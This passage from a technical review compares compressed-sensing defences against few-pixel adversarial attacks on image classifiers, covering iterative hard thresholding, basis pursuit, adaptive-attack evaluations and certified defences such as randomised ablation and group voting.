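| 20 | 57.5 | 90.8 | 41.6 | 85.3 |
| 30 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 24.8 | 83.1 |
| 40 | 32.4 | 81.3 | 20.3 | 82.7 |
| 55 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 80.2 |

With 30 changed pixels, IHT restored 92% of the lost accuracy for clothing and 78% for digits. The gap was wider under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which reduced accuracy to zero on both collections. IHT raised it to 85.7% for clothing, close to the 87.8% on clean images, but only to 72.8% for digits, compared with 99.0% on clean images. In this test, IHT used each image's exact number of changed pixels as t.

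Larger images are harder to correct because they need more coefficients. Bafna and colleagues suggest correcting them block by block, as JPEG compresses them, provided the corruption is spread over many blocks. But the uniqueness limit restricts kt to at most 4 in an 8-by-8 block with the cosine transform, so one corrupted pixel is safe only if the block has no more than four large coefficients.

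### A patch instead of scattered pixels

An adversarial patch puts all the corruption in one place. These tests used the toaster patch, a disc that must be about 80 pixels across in a 224-by-224 image, so it covers roughly 5,000 pixels, or a tenth of the picture. Even if a defender knew the patch's position, uniqueness would be guaranteed only for k = 1.

Bafna and colleagues therefore used a separate method, Patchwise IHT, to find the patch rather than to recover the image exactly. It runs IHT for each square block of the image, confining the corruption estimate to that block, and then keeps the block whose removal leaves the sparsest image. (The pseudocode compares the l2 norms of the recovered coefficients rather than sparsity.) The classifier was a standard pretrained network that had not been trained on reduced images.

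On 700 photographs, the patch lowered the share of correct labels from 76.4% to 12.0%, and Patchwise IHT raised it to 59.7%. The network labelled 85.7% of the patched images as toasters, but only 4.7% after correction. This improvement depends on knowing that the corruption forms one compact block, so it provides little evidence of how well IHT would correct scattered pixels.

### The 2019 comparison with basis pursuit

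*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* tested both methods on the same classifiers. It added CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs, and treated each colour channel as a separate image. The networks were trained on both the original and the reduced images. Clean accuracy was 84.9% on CIFAR-10, 98.8% on MNIST and 91.8% on Fashion-MNIST.

| Images and attack | Average pixels changed | Attacked | IHT | Basis pursuit |
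|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 18 | 8.7% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 34 | 2.7% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 15 | 0.9% | 84.2% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 17 | 56.5% | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 5.3% | 84.1% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA | 17 | 62.6% | 83.3% | 72.0% |

IHT gave higher accuracy in five of the six cases, by 11 to 28 percentage points. Each test used 1,000 images, so gaps that large are not due to chance. Basis pursuit was 4 points more accurate in the sixth case, CIFAR-10 under JSMA, but that gap could be due to chance.

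The recovery theorems explain none of these results. For MNIST, k was 40 and t was about 15, so kt was about 600. With the cosine transform, the IHT theorem requires kt to be at most 7, and the sparse explanation is guaranteed to be unique only when kt is at most 49. The basis pursuit theorem requires √(ckt/n) to be below 1, but here it is about 1.7. A flatter transform would not be enough, since even the Fourier transform guarantees uniqueness only for kt below 196. On CIFAR-10, IHT kept 500 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel. At that k, no transform can guarantee uniqueness against more than 12 corrupted entries per channel.

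Dhaliwal and Hambrook acknowledge that t is far too large for both theorems. They suggest that [F I] may nearly preserve the lengths of most sparse vectors even if it doesn't for some, and they leave the analysis to later work. The classifier also doesn't need recovery as accurate as the theorems guarantee, because it can still label a somewhat inaccurate image correctly.

### Why did IHT do better?

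The 2019 paper attributes this to IHT's smaller recovery error in a separate test. That test added random values between 0 and 1 to a few random pixels in each of 500 images per collection. The table gives the average error in the k largest coefficients and the average bound from the theorems, both in the l2 norm.

| Images | IHT, error | IHT, bound | Basis pursuit, error | Basis pursuit, bound |
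|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 17.6 | 20.1 | 886 |
| MNIST | 0.19 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 386 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 306 |

On the greyscale images, however, IHT had k = 4 and t = 3, while basis pursuit had k = t = 8. On CIFAR-10, k was 5 for IHT and 10 for basis pursuit, and t was unchanged for each method. The average number of corrupted pixels was about 1.5 for IHT and 4 for basis pursuit. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the heavier corruption. The bounds for basis pursuit are also too large to be informative, since a 28-by-28 image with pixel values up to 1 cannot have an l2 norm above 28.

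Some of the error of basis pursuit would arise even without corruption. Suppose the coefficients are (10, 6, 3, 1) and k = 2. The tail (3, 1) has length 3.16, and the defender sets the tolerance η to that value. If basis pursuit assigns nothing to the corruption, it minimises the l1 norm within the tolerance by reducing each coefficient by 1.73, or to zero if it is smaller. The result, (8.27, 4.27, 1.27, 0), is 2.76 away from the target (10, 6, 0, 0). Keeping the two largest coefficients would have given the target exactly.

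This shrinkage may also have reduced the classifiers' accuracy, because they had trained on images with full-size coefficients. Accuracy on clean images after basis pursuit would show how large the effect was, but the 2019 paper does not report it.

Another possible cause is that the basis pursuit program in these tests had no weight λ on the corruption. A digit is a few bright strokes on a black background, and basis pursuit may have treated parts of the strokes as corruption, as it does with the bright line in the earlier example. For k = 40 and t = 15, the weight √(k/t) would be 1.6. Nobody appears to have tried it on these images.

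On CIFAR-10, IHT also returned fewer coefficients, 500 per image channel, while the basis pursuit reconstructions used all 1,024. A fair test would give both methods the same images, corruption and k, and include the weighted program.

IHT was also faster. Dhaliwal and Hambrook solved basis pursuit with a general-purpose convex solver, which slowed considerably on larger images, while IHT slowed much less.

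Despite these results, the conference version of the work, *Compressive Recovery Defense* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2020), turned to basis pursuit. Its abstract names this as the recovery method for l0 attacks and does not mention IHT or a reason for the choice.

### Basis pursuit against dense attacks

Both versions also cover attacks that change every pixel a little. When the attack has a bounded l2 norm, basis pursuit uses F alone instead of [F I]. In the 2019 paper, it restored accuracy to 92.4% on MNIST, 78.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 72.3% on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack. Accuracy under DeepFool, another l2 attack, was within 2 percentage points of these figures.

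When the attack instead limits the largest change to any pixel, the defence uses the Dantzig selector, another l1 program that limits how strongly the unexplained remainder can correlate with any wave pattern. It restored accuracy to 74.7% on MNIST, 57.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 49.4% on CIFAR-10.

The theorems behind these defences hold for any k, but their guarantees are weak. If the attack has length at most η, the theorem for basis pursuit bounds the error by 6η. Skipping recovery and computing Fᵀy gives an error of at most η, because Fᵀ preserves lengths. For the Dantzig selector, the bound is smaller than η only if k is below n/36, which is about 22 for a 28-by-28 image, but the experiments used k = 40.

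### How much would plain compression achieve?

Accuracies are reported for clean, attacked and recovered images, but not for a simple alternative: attacked images reduced to their k largest coefficients without estimating the corruption. A single pixel with an extreme value would defeat this method, but pixels in an image file cannot take such values.

In the 2019 paper's one-pixel test, the attack reduced accuracy on the enlarged colour photographs from 77.4% to 0%, and IHT restored it to 71.8%. The test did not include basis pursuit. It also does not show whether estimating the corruption made any difference, because if the attack does not alter which coefficients are largest, plain compression to 275 of the 15,625 coefficients would leave at most 7% of the change at the attacked pixel.

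For a 28-by-28 image with k = 40, plain compression removes 95% of the energy of a single-pixel change on average, and at least about 80% for any pixel. An attacker can choose several pixels whose effects reinforce one another, so a larger share of the energy may survive an attack on 15 pixels.

Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, used plain compression alone to defend against small changes to every pixel rather than sparse corruption. They prove that for a linear classifier with random weights, compression reduces the effect of the attack by a factor of roughly k/n, as long as the attack does not change which coefficients are kept. In their experiments, keeping 1% to 5% of the coefficients gave the best balance between removing the attack and preserving the image. They note that l0 attacks are easier to see but easier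 to carry out, for example with a sticker.

### The defence that adds CoSaMP

Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, designed a defence to work without knowing the type of attack. Their algorithm chooses among CoSaMP and three versions of basis pursuit. It tries one method at a time and checks the size and spread of what the method leaves unexplained. If these fit the type of attack the method is meant for, the method's score rises, and otherwise it falls. Methods with higher scores are more likely to be chosen in the next round.

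This defence uses a different model from the rest of this comparison. Gupta and colleagues place the sparse error in the coefficients, so y = F(x + e), whereas an l0 attack such as JSMA changes pixels. An error in a coefficient looks exactly like signal, so no method can separate the two by sparsity. The recovery methods therefore work with F alone and never estimate which pixels were corrupted.

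With F alone, the four methods become almost the same:

- CoSaMP's least-squares refit changes nothing, because the columns of F are perpendicular. CoSaMP therefore just keeps the k largest entries of Fᵀy, which is plain compression.
- Each version of basis pursuit moves all coefficients towards zero by a common amount, as in the four-coefficient example. The versions differ only in their tolerance, which on MNIST is 0.3, 1.12 or 2.25. This does not change the order of the coefficients, so the k largest stay the same, apart from any that reach zero.

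If the solver finishes its work, all four methods therefore keep the same coefficients and differ only in how much they shrink them.

The results are therefore a rough substitute for the missing test of plain compression. On MNIST, with k = 80 and a JSMA budget of 20 pixels, accuracy rose from 0% to 94.9%. IHT reached 90.8% at the same budget in Bafna and colleagues' tests, though with a different network and half as many coefficients. On CIFAR-10, with k = 300 and a budget of 35 pixels, accuracy rose from 12.4% to 71.6%, measured on only 250 images. These figures suggest that compression alone may account for much of the benefit, but only a test on the same attacked images could confirm whether it does.

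Gupta and colleagues incorrectly list 55.9% as the accuracy of Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence on MNIST under JSMA. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's 2019 paper gives that figure for basis pursuit under the Carlini–Wagner attack. For JSMA, it gives 67.4% with basis pursuit and 90.1% with IHT, so Gupta and colleagues' defence outperforms IHT by about 5 percentage points rather than 39.

### Thresholding and basis pursuit as network layers

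A related line of work builds the two ideas into the classifier itself. The noise in this work may affect every pixel but has small total energy, so the results do not apply directly to a few large errors.

Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, start from the observation that an ordinary network layer is a thresholding step. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix Dᵀ, subtracts a constant β and sets negative results to zero. If the input is D times a sparse non-negative vector, this gives a crude estimate of that vector. A more careful layer would find the estimate by basis pursuit, minimising

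ξ‖z‖₁ + ½‖D z − input‖²

over z, for some positive weight ξ. The final layer is a linear classifier that works on the sparse vector.

For a single layer, let s be the number of non-zero entries, μ the coherence of D, and r the ratio of the smallest to the largest non-zero entry. As the length of the noise goes to zero, the guarantee for thresholding requires s to be below ½(1 + r/μ), and the guarantee for basis pursuit requires s to be at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ). With μ = 0.05 and r = ½, the guarantee covers up to 5 non-zero entries for thresholding and 7 for basis pursuit. If all non-zero entries are equal, the limit for thresholding rises to 10 and the limit for basis pursuit stays at 7. Romano and colleagues' description of the basis pursuit condition as less strict therefore holds only when the entries differ enough in size.

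Basis pursuit has a clearer advantage in accuracy. Its error is at most 7.5ε, which falls to zero as the noise does. Thresholding leaves an error even without noise, because the other entries interfere with each estimate and the layer then subtracts β. With s = 4, μ = 0.05 and entries between 1 and 2, the bound on the error in each entry is at least 0.7 however small the noise is.

In tests on synthetic data with four non-zero entries, the two kinds of layer performed similarly when D had fewer columns than rows. When D had 150 columns and 100 rows, its coherence was too high for thresholding to have a guarantee, and basis pursuit was visibly more robust. Romano and colleagues then trained networks of both kinds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under an attack that took a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs, the basis pursuit networks were more accurate on all three datasets.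 The theorems do not apply to this test because each network learned its own matrices.

These results are consistent with the better accuracy of IHT in the 2019 table, because the experiments compare one round of thresholding with several, rather than IHT with l1 minimisation. The thresholding layer makes a single pass, while IHT repeats its correction many times. The basis pursuit layers in the experiments also consisted of repeated thresholding steps, and with no repetitions they reduce to ordinary layers.

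Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, object that this theory's assumptions are hard to meet and to check in practice, since every image must come from a known sparse model. They replace the model with the encoder gap, which a defender can measure on each image. In an l1 program with penalty λ, the inner product between each column in use and the unexplained remainder has size exactly λ, and for every other column the size is at most λ. The encoder gap is the margin by which all but s columns stay below λ. If the gap is more than twice the length of the noise, the noise changes the sparse vector by at most a fixed multiple of the noise's length. The label then cannot change if the classifier's margin is large enough.

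With the encoder-gap certificate, the share of 200 MNIST digits that were both correctly labelled and certified was comparable to the share with randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Randomised smoothing needs many runs of the network, and its guarantee holds only with high probability, whereas the encoder-gap certificate is deterministic and quick to compute. Sulam and colleagues did not test a thresholding encoder.

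Their certificate cannot cover noise longer than λ/2, which was 0.10 or 0.15 in the experiments. The theory scales images to length at most 1. If a digit has length 9 before scaling, turning one pixel from black to white produces noise of length 0.11. A certificate of at most 0.15 can therefore cover one such change but not two.

### Newer defences

The experiments with IHT and basis pursuit date from 2018 to 2021 and used small images. No later work appears to have repeated the direct comparison. More recent defences also simplify an image before classifying it, but often learn the simplification from data instead of using a fixed cosine transform.

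*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) groups compression with other ways of processing the input, such as image transformations and dimensionality reduction. One of its examples is ComDefend, in which one neural network compresses the image and another reconstructs it. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses sparse principal component analysis, which describes images by patterns learned from the data, each involving only a few pixels. It found no earlier experiments that used this method to defend image recognition. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested learned compression models against attackers who adapt to the defence, and only the models that produce realistic, high-fidelity images gave meaningful protection.

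## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

The accuracies in the previous section come from attacks on the network alone, with the recovery step applied afterwards. A defence-aware attacker also knows the recovery step and looks for changes that survive it. A worst-case recovery theorem covers this attacker too, but it only guarantees that the recovered image is close to the original, and a classifier can still mislabel such an image.

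### From a nearby image to a correct label

Call the clean image with only its k largest coefficients the reduced image. Let m be the classifier's margin there, meaning the l2 distance to the nearest image with a different label. Let η be the length of the tail and C the multiplier in the recovery theorem. The transform preserves lengths, so the recovered image is within Cη of the reduced one. If k and t are in the theorem's range and the classifier labels the reduced image correctly, the defence is certain to give the right label when

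Cη < m.

If there is no tail, any positive margin m is enough. If Cη is larger than m, the recovered image may fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and an attacker can search for a corruption that puts it there.

The condition is demanding for handwritten digits. In *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, changes with an average length of 1.35 cut accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 0.9%, so the margin of a typical digit is at most about 1.35. For IHT with k = 4, one corrupted pixel and c = 2, the multiplier is 4.0, so the tail has to be shorter than 0.34. In a digit of length 9, the four largest coefficients would have to hold about 99.9% of the energy.

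For both methods, the average error bound on MNIST is far above the margin of 1.35. The average measured error was well below the margin for IHT and above it for basis pursuit, but these errors were measured only under random corruption, and an attacker would choose the most harmful corruption. An error larger than the margin does not always change the label, because it may point away from the nearest boundary.

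A defender never sees the reduced image, but can check the margin at the recovered image instead. If that margin is larger than Cη, the reduced image lies within it and has the same label. This would give a certificate for each image, provided the defender has reliable bounds on t and η and can compute a lower bound on the margin.

### Why the authors expected attacks to be difficult

Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that the recovered image may not always be close enough to the original to rule out adversarial examples within the error bound. They still expected attacks to be difficult, partly because many attacks use a network's derivatives and they regarded IHT as non-differentiable. They also suggested starting IHT from random vectors instead of zeros, so that the attacker cannot predict the recovered image. If there are only a few adversarial examples nearby, a randomised result will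 probably miss them. Their experiments started IHT from zeros because existing attacks had not been designed to defeat the defence.

The argument about derivatives is weak. Hard thresholding has a derivative everywhere except where entries tie for the last place. In the four-entry example with y = (11, 1, 1, 1), IHT converges to a coefficient of

⅔(y₂ + y₃ + y₄),

which is 2. As long as IHT keeps the same positions, this coefficient ignores the corrupted first entry completely and changes smoothly with the other three.

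Random starts also add less unpredictability than they seem to. If IHT has settled on a set of positions and the restricted isometry constant for k coefficients and t corrupted entries is below 1, only one pair of estimates on those positions is stable. Every start that leads to those positions therefore gives the same image. A network's scores also vary continuously with the pixels, so images close enough to a clearly mislabelled one are mislabelled too.

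According to the 2019 paper, it "appears non-trivial" to design an attack whose noise survives the convex solver, whether that solver is basis pursuit or the Dantzig selector. This judgement concerns the attacker's effort and doesn't limit the damage. Derivatives exist here too, at least in the simplest case, with real signals and η = 0. When the linear program for that case has a unique solution, the solution is a piecewise linear function of the data.

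NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper by Bafna and colleagues (2018), published its reviews. One reviewer asked whether an attacker could exploit the algorithm because it always gives the same output for the same input. Another liked the method but objected that the theorems show only approximate recovery of the large coefficients. This reviewer pointed to visible artefacts in some recovered images and thought an attacker might exploit them. The authors' reply did not remove this reviewer's doubt. The theorem allows a small error in every coefficient, and the reviewer noted that adversarial examples exist within such small errors.

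### The 2020 evaluation of iterative hard thresholding

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences. They included IHT because few defences against l0 attacks exist. Their attacker knew both the network and the recovery step, and they adapted an existing l0 attack to target the two together.

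The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels. Tramèr and colleagues compare this with 15 pixels for an undefended model, a figure from the 2017 paper that introduced the attack, and conclude that the difference is within the margin of error. They do not report accuracy at a fixed number of changed pixels, but the median means that about half of the successful attacks needed no more than 14.8. In the tests by Bafna and colleagues, IHT still gave the right label for 90.8% of digits with 20 changed pixels. The two attacks differ in their goals as well as their knowledge of the defence. The earlier attacker aimed for one particular wrong label, whereas any wrong label counted as a success in 2020.

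The undefended baseline is less certain than the comparison suggests. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, quote a mean of 8.5 pixels on MNIST from the same 2017 paper. Against that figure, IHT would have raised the number of pixels needed by about 70%. However, Tramèr and colleagues chose a faster version of their attack that changes more pixels than necessary. The evaluation is therefore consistent with a small benefit from IHT, but not with one as large as the original accuracies suggested.

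Those accuracies were already open to doubt. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing 25 pixels was enough to make people read a digit differently, yet Bafna and colleagues had reported 77.7% accuracy with 55 changed pixels. A classifier is unlikely to do that well against a strong attacker, so the figure probably reflects a weak attack.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the defence as fully differentiable, although the paper that proposed it says otherwise. Their evaluation does not cover random starts, though it lists averaging over a model's randomness as a standard technique for attacking randomised defences. More generally, Peck and Goossens (2024), in *Robust width*, say that defences that simplify the image, such as JPEG compression, often seem robust only because attacks fail to compute useful derivatives. An attacker who knows this can get around the problem.

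No published work appears to have tested the basis pursuit version against an attacker who knows the defence, so its accuracy under such an attack is unknown. Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence to represent each idea, so their omission of this version is not evidence for or against its robustness.

### Certifying the label by hiding pixels

A test against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, makes this point about adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. For example, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports up to 55.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, against the strongest attack tested when the attacker may change 10 pixels. A better attack could lower that accuracy.

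A certificate proves that no change to t pixels can alter the label of a given image. Levine and Feizi obtain one without recovering the image at all. Their method, randomised ablation, works as follows:

1. Train a network on images in which all but g randomly chosen pixels are hidden.
2. For a new image, draw many random sets of g pixels and classify the image from each set alone.
3. Return the most common label, and estimate the share p of all possible sets that produce it.

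A changed pixel can affect the result only for sets that contain it. If the attacker changes t of the n pixels, the share of sets that contain at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(n − t, g)/C(n, g),

where C(n, g) is the number of ways to choose g pixels from n. No label can gain or lose more than this share, so the winning label keeps its majority if p − Δ > ½.

For a 28-by-28 image with g = 45, one changed pixel affects 5.7% of the sets and eight affect 38%, so the label is safe against eight changed pixels if it wins more than 88% of the sets. Twelve changed pixels affect more than half of the sets, so this rule cannot certify any image against them. The defender estimates p from 10,000 random sets, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

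With g = 45, the method labelled 96.7% of clean MNIST digits correctly, and the median certificate was 8 pixels. This median counts mislabelled images as failures, so at least half of all test images were labelled correctly and had a certificate of at least 8 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the median was 7 pixels and clean accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an unprotected network. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the median was 16 pixels and clean accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 76.2% for an unprotected network. Showing the network more pixels improves accuracy but weakens the certificate. With g = 100, clean accuracy on MNIST rose to 98.8% and the median certificate fell to 4 pixels.

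Levine and Feizi also attacked the method on 275 digits. Their attack did not use derivatives and had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network in earlier work. The true median for their classifier therefore lies between the certified 8 and 31.

Randomised ablation relies on a different kind of redundancy from IHT and basis pursuit. It requires only that a network can recognise most digits from about 6% of their pixels, not a sparse transform or a bound on the tail. A label also contains much less information than an image. For digits with 40 cosine coefficients, the uniqueness limit guarantees recovery from only one corrupted pixel, but the label of a typical digit is provably safe against eight corrupted pixels.

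### Voting over separate groups of pixels

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) remove the randomness. They divide the pixels into non-overlapping groups, train a separate network on each group, and combine the networks' predictions by vote. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing it can change at most one vote.

Suppose eleven networks vote on a digit, with eight votes for "3", two for "8" and one for "5". Each vote that an attacker moves from "3" to "8" reduces the lead by two. Three changed pixels can bring the count to 5 to 5, but "3" still wins because ties go to the smaller label. A fourth changed pixel can make "8" the winner. The certificate is therefore 3 pixels, half the lead of six. It holds with certainty, whatever values the attacker gives the pixels and however much the attacker knows about the networks.

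The vote for "5" contributes nothing to this certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd make some use of it through a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading labels. This raised the median certificate from 9 to 12 pixels on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10. The next table compares the run-off method with randomised ablation, including Jia and colleagues' sharper analysis of ablation.

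| Method | MNIST, median certificate | MNIST, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, median certificate | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, original analysis | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
| Ablation, sharper analysis | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
| Group voting with run-off | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

The larger certificate comes partly from accepting lower accuracy, but group voting is also better at an equal budget. With a median certificate of 10 pixels, it labelled 96.1% of digits and 75.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

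It is also much faster, certifying a digit in 3 milliseconds compared with 0.7 seconds for ablation, which has to classify up to 100,000 partly hidden copies. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who corrupts the same pixels in the training images, since those pixels still influence only one network.

The defender should group the pixels so that each network sees pixels from across the whole image, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. On CIFAR-10, regularly spaced groups raised the share of images certified at a given budget by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups.

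### Certified budgets in 2025 and 2026

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a larger median certificate for scattered pixels than 12 on MNIST or 13 on CIFAR-10. Recent progress has mostly been on related problems.

A verifier can check an ordinary network's robustness to few-pixel changes exactly, without hiding pixels or holding a vote. Checking every set of positions separately is infeasible for more than two changed pixels. CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), instead groups the positions into larger sets, so that every possible choice of changed pixels falls within at least one of them. It checks each large set at once and splits only those that fail.

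Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, speed up CoVerD by bounding the effect of few-pixel changes more tightly. Suppose changing each of three pixels can lower the value of a network unit by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively, and the attacker may change two. The largest possible drop is 3 + 11.55 = 14.55. Letting all three pixels change gives a bound of 15.95, and an l1-type constraint alone gives 2 × 11.55 = 23.1. The l1 bound is looser because it allows both changes to be applied to one pixel, pushing it beyond its permitted range. Combining the l1 constraint with the permitted ranges gives the exact value for a linear function.

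On the hardest tests, the tighter bound made CoVerD about three times as fast on average, with a limit of five hours per image on eight GPUs. Exact checks of one CIFAR-10 network showed that 61 of 70 correctly labelled images were safe against every possible change to a single pixel.

Defences can handle many more corrupted pixels when the pixels form a compact patch, because there are far fewer places to put a patch than ways to scatter the same number of pixels. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5% accuracy under attack for a patch covering 2% of the image, and 84.5% on clean images. But patch certificates can depend heavily on the patch's shape. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on CIFAR-10, an earlier patch defence certified between 0% and 72.7% of images against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on the rectangle's proportions. Group voting certified 41.6% of images against any arrangement of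 24 pixels, including scattered ones.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies models that take both text and images. The attacker can change a limited number of text tokens and add noise of limited l2 norm to the image. Allowing even one changed token made certified accuracy fall much faster as the image noise grew.

### The robust-width certificate

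Peck and Goossens use compressed sensing and connect a recovery bound directly to the classifier's label. Their defence resembles denoised smoothing, a form of randomised smoothing in which a neural network removes the noise from each noisy copy of the input before it is classified. They replace that network with an l1 program that needs no training.

The proof uses the robust width property. Let Φ be the measurement matrix and ‖u‖₁ the l1 norm of the coefficients of an image u. The property holds with constants ρ and α if

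‖Φu‖ ≤ α‖u‖ implies ‖u‖ < ρ‖u‖₁.

Any image whose measurements are close to zero must therefore have its energy spread over many coefficients. This condition resembles the null-vector test for basis pursuit, but it also covers vectors that the matrix maps close to zero.

Let ε be a bound on the length of the noise, and let E be the l1 distance from the clean image's coefficients to the nearest ones in the chosen sparse model. If ρ is small enough, the recovery error is at most

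2ε/α + 4ρE.

Like the condition Cη < m, the certificate compares this kind of error with the classifier's robustness, but the error bound now grows with the size of the attack.

The certificate covers noise of limited l2 norm, and Peck and Goossens also consider limits on the largest change to any pixel. The certificate does not cover l0 attacks. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* likewise proves certificates only for noise limited in the first two ways. In ImageNet tests, Peck and Goossens capped the change to each pixel at values from 4/255 to 32/255 of the brightness range. Against attackers with full access to the model, the defence came close to the best published accuracy for some classifiers, without adversarial training.

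The certificate covers an l0 attack only if the defender treats the changed pixels as general noise. With brightness between 0 and 1, changing 15 pixels can produce noise of length √15, or about 3.9. If the measurements preserve lengths, α is below 1, so the error bound is at least 7.7 even for a perfectly sparse image. That is more than five times the typical margin of 1.35 for a handwritten digit.
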